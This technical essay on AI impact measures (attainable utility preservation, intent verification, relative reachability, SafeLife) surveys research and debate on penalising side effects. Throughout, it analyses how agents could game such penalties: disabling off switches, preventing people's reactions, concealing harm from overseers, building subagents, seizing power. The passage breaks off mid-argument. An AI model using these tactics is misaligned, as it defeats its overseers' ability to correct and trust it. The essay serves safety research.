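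Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road will crash at any moment if its driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would count as no impact. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would need a different default for every kind of task.

### The workshop under each penalty

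The person's reaction is a harder case than the sushi because the agent causes it. Suppose the person will respond to the first clip by taking down the shelves, which the agent can't put back up. Nobody would have touched the shelves if the agent had never acted, so the inaction-from-start baseline penalizes the agent 1/2 once they are down and nothing if it has stopped the person. The proof about interference doesn't cover this case because it considers an agent without a task, which makes no clips and so has no reaction to prevent.

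Under stepwise inaction, the penalty depends on whether the agent first makes a clip or stops the person. If it makes a clip first, it is penalized at that step for the coming loss of the shelves, and stopping the person afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. If it stops the person before making any clips, both predicted futures contain the same shelves, so there is no penalty for that step or for the clips that follow. Stepwise inaction thus prevents ex post offsetting but not ex ante offsetting, the tactic Turner wanted intent verification to stop.

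The table compares the penalties with the granular form of intent verification. "Raises" and "lowers" refer to the agent's total penalty. The second and third columns assume that the agent can't restore oil it found on the floor but can repeat a spill of its own. The reachability measures use γ_r = 0.99, and the reaction is large enough for each measure to register it.

| Rule | Break the vase | Wipe up oil it found | Wipe up its own spill | Prevent the reaction |
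|---|---|---|---|---|
| State distance, starting state | raises | raises | lowers | lowers |
| Low-impact variables, AI on or off | hardly registers | hardly registers | hardly registers | lowers |
| Whitelist | raises | free if listed | free if listed | lowers |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | raises | raises | lowers slightly | lowers |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | raises | raises | no benefit | lowers if done before the first clip |
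| Future tasks, with baseline | raises | raises | lowers slightly | lowers |
| Intent verification, granular form | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |

Most of the penalties protect the vase, which intent verification can't do. None of them reliably protects the person's freedom to react, and most give the agent a reason to take it away. Intent verification always forbids the agent from preventing that reaction. Replacing it with one of these penalties would therefore gain protection for the vase but lose reliable protection for the person's freedom to react. The change would help little with cleanup, because even where wiping up the oil carries no penalty, the agent loses a clip by doing it.

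Perhaps the penalty could leave out whatever people do in response to the agent. The agent would then have no reason to stop the person from taking down the shelves, but it could escape the penalty by provoking or persuading someone else to break the vase. Turner worked on this trade-off in 2018 and called the second problem scapegoating. He came to doubt that any concise rule could prevent both interference and scapegoating without a judgement about which kinds of influence over people are acceptable.

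### Whether a measure can do without human values

Turner wanted an impact measure that does not depend on human values, since designers would rely on it when they had failed to give the AI the right values. Barnett quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who doubted that such a measure could also prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do something useful.

The constant penalty of 1.01, under which the agent never acts, illustrates the problem. It works with any goal in any environment, is trivial to compute and gives the agent nothing to offset. It fails Turner's requirements that the penalty grow with the size and irreversibility of the impact, but it meets nearly all the others. A list of safety properties is therefore little help in judging a measure unless someone also shows what the agent can still do.

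Armstrong and Levinstein had already explained why it might be hard to make such an AI useful. If a designer gradually lowers the penalty weight, much as Turner would raise N, the AI might do nothing for a million small reductions, then go straight from doing nothing to acting dangerously at the next one. There may be no setting at which it acts safely, because news that the AI had done anything could affect the economy or the development of other AIs.

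Their answer is to exempt the effect the designer wants. This takes some knowledge of human values, but much less than a list of everything that could go wrong. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and without the AI a random device would do so. The penalty compares the world with the AI to the world without it, but only in cases where the recommended stock beats all the others. The random device would pick that stock one time in a thousand, and the AI has to make the world resemble one in which it did. The AI can give excellent advice but has a reason to avoid other large effects.

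They also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and considers only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser receives both correct coordinates and hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

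Another reply is that a measure can ignore values if it protects people's ability to pursue whatever they value. One critic had argued that if people cared enough about being better than machines at games, a program that beat them at Go would be a catastrophe, and that no value-free measure could detect this. Turner answered that people could still switch the program off and go on playing, so they would lose little they couldn't recover. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that a single event can permanently defeat some goals, such as the goal that no one ever cause an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people's goals take this form.

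The discussion of Krakovna's post brought the two sides closer. Armstrong argued that a measure has to draw on knowledge of what things are, because it matters if a pedestrian dies and hardly matters if a pigeon flies off the road. Krakovna replied that the measure of deviation can distinguish the two, since the pedestrian's death removes more options. Koen Holtman, who had also worked on penalties for lost options, asked whether tuning such a measure could reproduce people's views about running over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. Krakovna then agreed that impact measures probably can't avoid such knowledge altogether. She hoped that an AI could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

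Turner thought that a measure could stop an AI from seizing power without knowing what people value, and he considered that its more important purpose. He agreed that the measure would need to know what people value to stop the AI from running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. The eight-state workshop supports his view of side effects, since the vase and the puddle each account for half the states and only a person's preferences distinguish them. Whether a measure can prevent an AI from seizing power without knowing people's values remained open.

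A side-effect penalty can also use human judgement in its baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, that compares an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge how well the agent performs, but it could also serve in a side-effect penalty. A workshop owner who made the decisions would probably wipe up the oil and would have no reason to stop anyone from reacting to the clips, so the penalty could treat the two acts differently. However, the agent would have to predict the owner's choices, and a wrong prediction would make the penalty wrong too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* goes further by using only the user's authorisation, with no baseline state.

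By 2019, Turner no longer wanted his list of requirements to guide the work, though he thought Shah's three were about right. In a comment on Barnett's post, he proposed starting from how people correct an AI, which is to give it a goal, see what it does and improve the goal. This fails if the AI has meanwhile made what people want much harder to achieve, or if it has become too powerful for them to correct. He also said that introducing AUP with a penalty over all utility functions had been a mistake.

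## Preserving the ability to reach other goals, without intent verification

Turner left intent verification out of his published papers on AUP. The first, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, appeared a few months after the 2018 proposal and kept only the impact penalty, in a form simple enough for a small learning agent to calculate. The experiments described here show how well the penalty works without intent verification, and there seems to be no published test of intent verification itself.

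### The simplified penalty

Instead of using every computable goal, the designer supplies a short list of auxiliary goals, each written as a reward function R_i. Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility of R_i after action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

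where R is the reward for the task. The denominator is what the agent could attain for all the auxiliary goals after waiting, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The weight λ does the work of Turner's impact budget. A designer who suspects that R leaves out a great deal would choose a larger λ.

The list need not include the goal people have in mind. The paper assumes that designers will correct R once they see what the agent does. An agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the corrected one.

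As written, the formula misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. If the agent waits once, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. With γ at 0.996, the numerator is 1, whereas comparing a running agent with a stopped one would give 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. The paper's planning agents therefore predict what happens over several steps of waiting after each action, as in the 2018 formula.

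The workshop example uses six auxiliary goals: vase whole, vase broken, floor oily, floor clean, shelves up and shelves down. Each scores 1 if the workshop ends up that way. The agent can reach any of them after waiting, so the denominator is 6. We set λ to 0.67, the paper's default, and ignore discounting.

- Breaking the vase puts one goal out of reach, for a penalty of 0.67 × 1/6, or about 0.11. A clip earns 0.05, so the agent makes its clips carefully.
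- Wiping up oil that the agent found, and can't put back, also loses one goal and incurs the same 0.11. The agent leaves the oil.
- If the agent spilled the oil and could spill more, wiping it up carries no penalty but takes the time of one clip. The agent leaves this oil too.
- Suppose the person will take down the shelves for good after the first clip. That clip then incurs 0.11, and ten clips score 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39. If the agent first makes sure the person won't respond, all six goals stay within reach, and nine clips score 0.45.

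So the agent prevents the person's reaction. This is ex ante offsetting, and the granular form of intent verification would have forbidden it.

### The grid worlds of 2018

Turner had already tested the original AUP in seven grid worlds, with no mention of intent verification in the set-up. In six of them, the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog, stopping a person from eating sushi, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or disabling its off switch. In the seventh, it was supposed to break an obstacle only if a building was on fire. The main AUP agent planned ahead with access to the simulator. A second agent learned by trial and error and could compare acting with waiting over only one step.

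Turner described failures only for the second agent, with the dog and the off switch. The planning agent passed the dog safely, but only by waiting until near the end of its plan. Someone had predicted this delay early in the work. It could make an AUP agent slow at any job it mustn't leave half done.

These worlds were easy tests for AUP. The auxiliary goals covered the possible positions of the board, so the penalty would almost certainly register a broken vase. Turner also relayed an objection that such tests were like demonstrating the intelligence of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, by having it learn tic-tac-toe.

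### Random goals and altered penalties

The paper's experiments were more demanding because the agent had 30 auxiliary goals chosen at random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. In each of five small worlds, the agent could move in four directions or wait, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect, a deduction the agent couldn't see. They changed one part of the penalty at a time. The planning agents looked nine steps ahead with perfect models.

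| Agent | Crate into corner | Bump into person | Disable off switch | Return vase to belt | Block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, learning, one-step comparison | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
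| AUP, inaction from the start | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The random goals worked surprisingly well. In the crate world, five were enough, although none was likely to resemble "keep the crate out of the corner". According to the paper, the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so a jammed crate lowers the best attainable score for many of them.

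The altered penalties failed in ways that Krakovna and colleagues had already seen. Using the starting state as the baseline led to interference, using inaction from the start led to offsetting, and counting only losses led the agent to disable its off switch. With relative reachability as the experimenters ran it, the agent also put the vase back and disabled the switch, but they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value. AUP's advantage in these tests therefore comes more from those two choices than from measuring the ability to achieve goals instead of the ability to reach states.

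In the off-switch test, the agent can't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome is that it fails its task. A commenter on the 2018 version pointed out that the switch could represent either a supervisor's decision or an ordinary obstacle. The penalty treats the two alike, and an agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't very useful.

λ also has a ceiling in these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing for any auxiliary goal. The numerator then equals the denominator, and the agent scores 1 − λ for finishing. Above 1, it never finishes. The paper suggests starting high and lowering λ until the agent becomes effective.

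Intent verification would have added little here. It would forbid returning the vase, which earns nothing once the agent has the reward, and would probably forbid blocking the pallet, but the stepwise baseline already prevents both. It would allow the agent to disable the switch, since that helps the agent reach its goal. In the crate world, intent verification would probably have done harm. The safe route there is a detour, and the granular form of the test would forbid part of it, as it did with the detour around the baby.

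### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a much larger test world, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns, like the vase, don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been if the agent had not acted. A score of zero means no side effects, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

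The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how well it could maximise this number from different situations. It then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

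The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

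An agent with a simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, that agent wandered and usually earned nothing. A second version of AUP, which replaced the compressing network with a random formula, cut side effects by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others. The choice of auxiliary goal therefore matters even when the goal carries no information about the green cells.

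This is reasonable evidence that AUP works beyond toy worlds. However, the agents still disturbed many green patterns, and Turner and colleagues tested them in the same environments they had trained in. In another experiment, on the easy building task, side effects tended to rise with the number of training environments. AUP had fewer side effects than PPO even with its worst settings, and one version still did well when every episode took place in a new environment. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, though adding goals had helped in the small grid worlds. The paper does not explain this, which makes it hard to predict how AUP would behave elsewhere.

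SafeLife can't test the cleanup case because its score counts any change to the green patterns as a side effect, even one that people might welcome.

### Agents too weak to game the penalty

Most of the tactics that intent verification was meant to stop require an agent to build something. To hide its growing abilities, for example, an agent needs a device that can detect which goal it is pursuing. An agent that can only walk, bump into things and wait has no such device. The Game of Life can in principle run any computation on an infinite grid, so a highly capable SafeLife player might build useful devices out of cells, but the agents of 2020 were far from capable of this.

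These experiments show that an agent can do useful work under the penalty when it has little opportunity to game the penalty. They tested whether the agent would put back a rescued vase or interfere with a process already under way, but they did not test masked subagents, delaying devices or an agent that manages people's reactions in advance. Turner (2022) included both the grid-world and SafeLife papers in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote there that he was not presenting an approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

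A more recent extension applies AUP's formula to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable utility with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for a proposed action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system then adjusts λ after every action:

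$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η controls how fast λ adjusts. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions offset one fully harmful action. Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent, with violations close to the chosen rate.

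That deals with the choice of λ, which the earlier papers left to trial and error. But the guarantee covers only the harm that ℓ records, so it doesn't prevent concealment. An agent that broke a vase and hid the pieces would look harmless, and λ would fall. The absolute value also discourages cleaning up. If an overseer scores a clean floor above an oily one, wiping up the oil moves that score away from the default and adds to the penalty.

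### Preserving what other people can achieve

AUP protects the agent's own abilities in the hope that this also protects people's abilities. Two recent works start from the limitation that this protects people only indirectly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) lets the agent pursue its own objective subject to the constraint that it avoids harming others. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda, would protect a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents.

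Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had earlier built other people's prospects into the agent's reward. Their agent finishes its work and then others use the same place. When the agent ends in state s′, its reward for the last step is

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where r₁ is the task reward, each V describes how well someone could do from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability that this description is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh the agent's reward against everyone else's. On earlier steps, the agent receives only α₁r₁.

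One of their experiments used a version in which two agents work at the same time and the first receives a share of the second's reward. Both need the only key to a factory. With α₁ at 1, the first agent's behaviour depends on α₂:

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
| from about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | returns the key |
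| above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the second agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90 on the second agent's interests is enough. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 and saves the other 8, which requires a weight above 1. A small weight therefore achieves nearly all the benefit, at least when someone has told the first agent what the second one wants.

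Suppose the next person to use the workshop values a whole vase at 0.10 and a clean floor at 0.10, and set α₁, α₂ and γ to 1 in the original formula. Breaking the vase then lowers the agent's reward by 0.10. Wiping up the oil gains the agent 0.10 and loses it a clip worth 0.05, so it wipes up the oil, whoever spilled it. The agent has no impact penalty, so it has no incentive to prevent the person's reaction in order to avoid one. The method treats the vase and the oil differently because the designer has supplied an estimate of what people value, which AUP was meant to work without.

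Caring about some people can still lead the agent to restrict others. In another example from the paper, agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. The first agent gives agent 2's reward a weight of 10, so it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take a longer route. In the workshop, the agent might likewise stop the person from taking down the shelves if someone else needed them.

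Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that counts only losses compared with the starting state. It would protect the vase but give the agent no reason to wipe up oil it found. They concede that under this version an agent might do harm and then just enough good to balance it. They also found that an agent may game the reward by never finishing, if finishing would bring a penalty for its effects on others. They prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, every step reduces the agent's reward, and the agent can always finish.

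### Checking that an optimiser favours no goal

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub, doubted that adding an impact penalty to the training score would help much, because a model may learn a goal that differs from the score, and changing the score doesn't necessarily fix that. He proposed using AUP's mathematics to inspect the model instead. If inspectors could separate a model's goal from its optimiser, the part that works out how to achieve a goal, they could check whether the optimiser serves every goal equally well. If it were much better at goals that are easy to specify, those goals would gradually win out over people's other values, even in a model that was trying to help.

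For an optimiser f and a set of goals Y, the measure is

$$\text{neutrality}(f,Y)=\operatorname{stdev}_{y\in Y}\bigl(V_y(f(y))-V_y(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

V_y(f(y)) is how well goal y fares when f pursues it, and V_y(∅) is how well it fares if the agent does nothing. A low value means f helps all the goals about equally.

One possible optimiser for the workshop can raise the score for clips by 0.50 or, if told to clean instead, the score for a clean floor by 0.50. A second can raise the clip score by 0.50 but the floor score by only 0.10. AUP uses the average size of the change, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the first has more impact by that measure. But the first is the neutral one, because the spread of its changes is 0, compared with 0.20 for the second. evhub dropped AUP's absolute value at Turner's suggestion, because otherwise an optimiser that raised one goal's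 score by 0.50 and lowered another's by 0.50 would also seem neutral.

This check can't replace intent verification, because it doesn't judge individual actions. A perfectly neutral optimiser will break the vase if its goal doesn't include protecting vases, and leave the oil on the floor if its goal doesn't include keeping the floor clean. The check would show the owner only that the optimiser could protect vases or clean floors just as well if asked.

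One commenter pointed out that the spread would be large even for an optimiser that favours no goal, because some goals respond to effort and others don't. For example, any competent optimiser can increase the number of paperclips, but none can make a perpetual motion machine. Rescaling the goals might help, but the commenter didn't know how. Another commenter worried that a deceptive model would appear neutral only while someone was checking. evhub replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model and not to its output, but agreed that such deception remains possible unless the model is myopic, roughly meaning that it doesn't plan for later consequences. The post left experiments to future work, along with the problem of choosing a set Y that contains everything people care about.

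## Penalising an agent for becoming better able to reach its own goal

An agent can become far more powerful without incurring a penalty under AUP if it keeps its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals steady. In 2020, Turner proposed dropping those goals and penalising the agent for becoming better able to earn its own reward. This version, agent-reward AUP, does not use intent verification. Turner wanted it to close the loopholes that auxiliary goals leave open and to be less strict, so that the agent could do ordinary work.

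The proposal rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to seize power. If the conjecture is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. The designer then doesn't need to know what people value, only how to measure the agent's power to reach its own goal, which the designer wrote.

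### Four changes to the penalty

Turner started from an AUP penalty with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. This is a fairly good proxy for power, because resources and control over people help an agent survive. But the agent could repeat the wireheading trick from 2018, using a machine that keeps its chance of survival at the original level whenever it starts to pursue survival. Turner made four changes to the penalty.

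1. *Use the agent's own reward, R, as the auxiliary goal.* An agent seeks power in order to earn more R, so Turner measured that directly. The agent can't become better at earning R while appearing no better at earning R. Nor can it gain by way of the penalised score, because that score is R minus a penalty and so can never exceed what the agent could earn in R alone.

2. *Ignore immediate reward.* After the first change, the agent incurs a penalty simply for earning reward now. Turner wanted to penalise only what the agent can earn afterwards. Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing reward one step at a time is safe.

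3. *Divide by what the agent loses by waiting.* The original penalty was divided by what the agent could attain after waiting, so it shrank as the agent grew more powerful. Turner thought that going from 0.9 to 0.99 of the possible reward probably involves taking power from people, whereas going from 0.5 to 0.9 may only require being more useful to them. The new divisor keeps the penalty substantial even when the absolute gain is small.

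4. *Count only increases.* A cautious plan often lowers what the agent could earn, and there are no longer any auxiliary goals to protect from losses. Filling an order for three clips also uses up the reward for filling it. With plenty of time left, the first clip leaves 2/3 still to earn, while waiting leaves 1, and a penalty with absolute value bars would count the difference against the agent.

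The result is the fifth equation in Turner's proposal:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\bigr)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s,∅) is the most it can expect from s if it waits first. The agent reaches state s_a by taking action a, and state s_∅ by waiting. If the divisor is zero, waiting is as good as any other action, and the agent must wait.

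The second machine in the workshop illustrates the effect of the changes. With ten steps left and no discounting, the agent can still earn 0.90 after buying the machine, compared with 0.80 after making a clip or waiting.

| Version of the penalty | Make a clip | Buy the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward as the auxiliary goal | 0.0625λ | 0.125λ |
| Ignoring immediate reward | 0 | 0.125λ |
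| Divided by the loss from waiting | 0 | λ |
| Counting only increases | 0 | λ |

In the final version, the penalty for buying is λ × (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80), or λ. An agent that buys at once scores 0.90 − λ, and one that makes ten clips on the old machine scores 0.50. So the agent buys only if λ is below 0.40. Above that, it keeps making clips on the old machine, which is what most owners would want.

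### The off-switch test

Turner reported one test of equation 5, in the small grid world where an agent must disable its off switch to reach its goal. The earlier learning agent, which uses auxiliary goals and compares acting with a single step of waiting, disables the switch whenever λ is at most 1. An agent using equation 5 disables it only when λ is at most 0.125. The agent incurs a penalty for the steps that lead to the goal, but not for reaching it.

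The improvement is less informative than it looks, because the formula charges nearly the same amount for every such step. Suppose action a is the best one for R, and neither a nor waiting earns anything immediately. With a discount of γ per step, V*(s) is γ times V*(s_a), and Q*(s,∅) is γ times V*(s_∅). The fraction is then

$$\frac{V^*_R(s_a)-V^*_R(s_\varnothing)}{\gamma\,V^*_R(s_a)-\gamma\,V^*_R(s_\varnothing)}=\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

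With γ close to 1, the penalty is about λ both for disabling the switch and for an ordinary step forward. At λ = 0.125, eight such penalties add up to 1, the whole reward for reaching the goal, so a route with about eight penalised steps would produce the threshold. If that is the explanation, an agent with a larger λ would refuse to walk that far even without a switch. The test doesn't show that equation 5 penalises disabling the switch any differently from an ordinary step.

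The flat penalty is also a problem for Turner's plan to lower λ slowly until the agent does something useful. This plan is safe only if any catastrophic plan incurs a much larger penalty, perhaps ten times as large, than the most impactful plan the designer would accept. But the agent incurs the same penalty, λ, for buying a machine that doubles output as for buying one that more than doubles it. The catastrophic plan's penalty is ten times as large only if the plan takes about ten times as many penalised steps.

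Turner did not consider the equation safe for a highly advanced AI, but he thought it had a chance of working. He also thought it greatly improved on the 2018 version because people could see what it rewarded.

### The opposite of intent verification

The table compares equation 5 with the granular form of intent verification. If the agent waits, it can still earn 0.45 in the ordinary workshop and 0.80 when the second machine is for sale.

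| Step | Left to earn afterwards | Penalty | Intent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a clip carefully | 0.45 | 0 | allows |
| Make a clip and break the vase | 0.45 | 0 | allows |
| Wipe up the oil | 0.45 | 0 | forbids |
| Prevent the person's reaction | 0.45 | 0 | forbids |
| *With a second machine for sale:* make a clip | 0.80 | 0 | allows |
| Buy the machine | 0.90 | λ | allows |

Neither rule protects the vase. Equation 5 lets the agent wipe up the oil without a penalty, but the agent still has no reason to give up a clip to do so. The agent is also free to prevent the person's reaction, but Equation 5 gives it no reason to, unlike the earlier versions of AUP. The equation depends only on what the agent can earn, and the reaction doesn't affect the output of clips, so preventing it would waste a step.

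Turner's 2018 test, intent verification, conflicts with his 2020 penalty, Equation 5, over preparatory steps. When neither a step nor waiting earns the agent anything immediately, intent verification allows the step only if it helps the agent's goal by leaving it with more to earn than waiting would. Equation 5 penalises the step under that same condition.

This makes equation 5 lenient in some cases where intent verification was too strict. For example, when a better machine is for sale, the agent can cut the wire for a two-step clip without a penalty, because it can still earn 0.80 whether it cuts or waits.

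But if no machine is for sale, the penalty for cutting the wire is λ. With ten steps left, the agent can still earn five clips if it cuts and four if it waits, so the penalty is λ × (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20). The finished clip is worth 0.05, so the agent makes it only if λ is below 0.05. If the designer sets λ that low, the agent will also buy the second machine in the workshop where one is for sale.

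One reader asked how such an agent could be superhuman at anything, since most real achievements require steps whose benefits come only later. Another worried that the agent would keep repeating an action with a small immediate reward instead of following a harmless plan with a larger reward later. Turner agreed that this was a drawback, and was sympathetic to the view that the agent's own reward isn't quite the right thing to penalise.

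The divisor creates a further problem. One commenter noticed that if the best available action is extremely good, the divisor is large, so merely good actions get only a small penalty. Suppose the workshop's supplier also sells a machine that raises output to 0.11 per step, and the agent can buy only one of the two.

- Buying the better machine now leaves 9 × 0.11 = 0.99. Waiting leaves 8 × 0.11 = 0.88.
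- Buying the original second machine leaves 0.90, so its penalty is λ × (0.90 − 0.88) ÷ (0.99 − 0.88), or about 0.18λ.

The agent now buys the second machine for any λ between about 0.11 and 2.2. Before the better machine went on sale, a λ of 0.40 was enough to stop the purchase. Turner replied to the commenter that rewards can be kept between 0 and 1, and that he expected a gap between the penalties for reasonable and catastrophic plans. The rewards in this example are already between 0 and 1.

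Equation 5 also has two of intent verification's faults. When the agent is told to make three clips and has time to spare, the divisor is zero, so the agent again waits until the last moment unless the designer discounts later clips.

The other fault is that the penalty can fail to deter concealment. In the coffee example with a lockable door, suppose the reward arrives with the coffee. The agent can lock the door and go straight over the baby, for a reward of 0.6, or take the detour, for a reward of 0.5. Equation 5 permits the detour and doesn't penalise the sidestep. But both routes contain three penalised steps, so they score 0.6 − 3λ and 0.5 − 3λ, and the agent locks the door whenever λ is low enough for it to fetch the coffee at all.

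### Whose ability the penalty protects

Krakovna objected that the agent's reward is the wrong thing to measure. Randomly chosen auxiliary goals might cover what that reward leaves out, but the reward itself can't. She concluded that agent-reward AUP can't prevent side effects even in principle, and the broken vase supports her conclusion. She also thought it misleading to present the proposal alongside the SafeLife results, which came from an agent with a different auxiliary goal.

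Rohin Shah explained the gap in the argument. A catastrophe for people is a large loss in their ability to get what they want, so a penalty has to protect that ability to prevent one. Agent-reward AUP instead limits the agent's ability to get what its reward R specifies, which is assumed to differ from what people want. This limit protects people's ability only if both abilities depend on how much power the agent has, and if penalising attainable R keeps that power low. Shah doubted that the penalty would keep it low, unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

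Turner answered that he had never meant the penalty to protect human values directly. He was asking how to get a superintelligent agent to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. Such an agent might well avoid breaking vases while people had power over it, because it would expect trouble if it did. He agreed that agent-reward AUP would do badly in SafeLife, where there is nobody to take power from.

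Krakovna replied that a catastrophe need not involve power. She gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Agent-reward AUP would penalise this AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. This is a strong counterexample because it requires only that the AI be careless about something the reward omits, without any exotic device or deception.

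Shah had a more basic doubt about whether optimising a goal can be separated from becoming more able to optimise it. He saw little difference between the two, except when an agent takes immediate reward, because optimising over time means doing things now that allow more of the goal to be achieved later. Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose boss asks for many paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. He thought the instruction seemed clear only because Turner had named the forbidden acts. Turner called these good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

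Shah also worked out what a simplified version of the penalty does. He assumed a deterministic world that stays still while the agent waits, rewards that depend only on the state, and a constant divisor, which can be absorbed into λ. If attainable reward never falls along the way, the penalties over a whole plan add up to

$$\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i\,\lambda\gamma\bigl(V^*(s_{i+1})-V^*(s_i)\bigr)=\lambda(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\ge 1}\gamma^i V^*(s_i)-\lambda\gamma V^*(s_0)$$

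The last term is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The rest penalises the agent for each state it passes through, in proportion to how good that state is for R. Shah thought this was more like methods that limit how hard an agent optimises than like a measure of power.

Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or to optimise its reward, depending on λ, and Shah's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent must choose a state to stay in for ever, where it receives a reward of r per step. Then V* is r ÷ (1 − γ), and the reward minus the penalty is r(1 − λ) per step. The agent chooses the state with the most reward if λ is below 1, just as it would without a penalty, and the state with the least if λ is above 1. No value of λ makes it choose a state in between. Equation 5 is more complicated, because its divisor changes from state to state, but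 the off-switch agent also goes from reaching its goal to not trying as λ passes a threshold.

Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations don't work as well as he had hoped. He remained slightly more optimistic about penalties based on the agent's own reward when the agent is superintelligent, but thought them "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife. Krakovna suggested a test in which an agent could simply put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The test would show whether any value of λ makes the agent simply put the strawberry on the plate, or whether the agent only switches between taking over the world and doing nothing.

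### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong raised a different problem in private correspondence that Turner published with his proposal. A commenter named Ofer had pointed it out first. Equation 5 measures what the agent could earn through its own future actions, so the agent can lower that measurement by restricting those actions in advance. The argument runs as follows:

1. The penalty for waiting is always zero. Once the agent has built a subagent that pursues R, it can wait for ever and pay nothing while the subagent works.
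2. Only the steps spent building the subagent can incur a penalty. Suppose that building takes N turns.
3. The agent programs the subagent so that, if it is finished in N turns, it first holds the agent back for one turn and then maximises R. If it is finished in N + 1 turns, it maximises R immediately.
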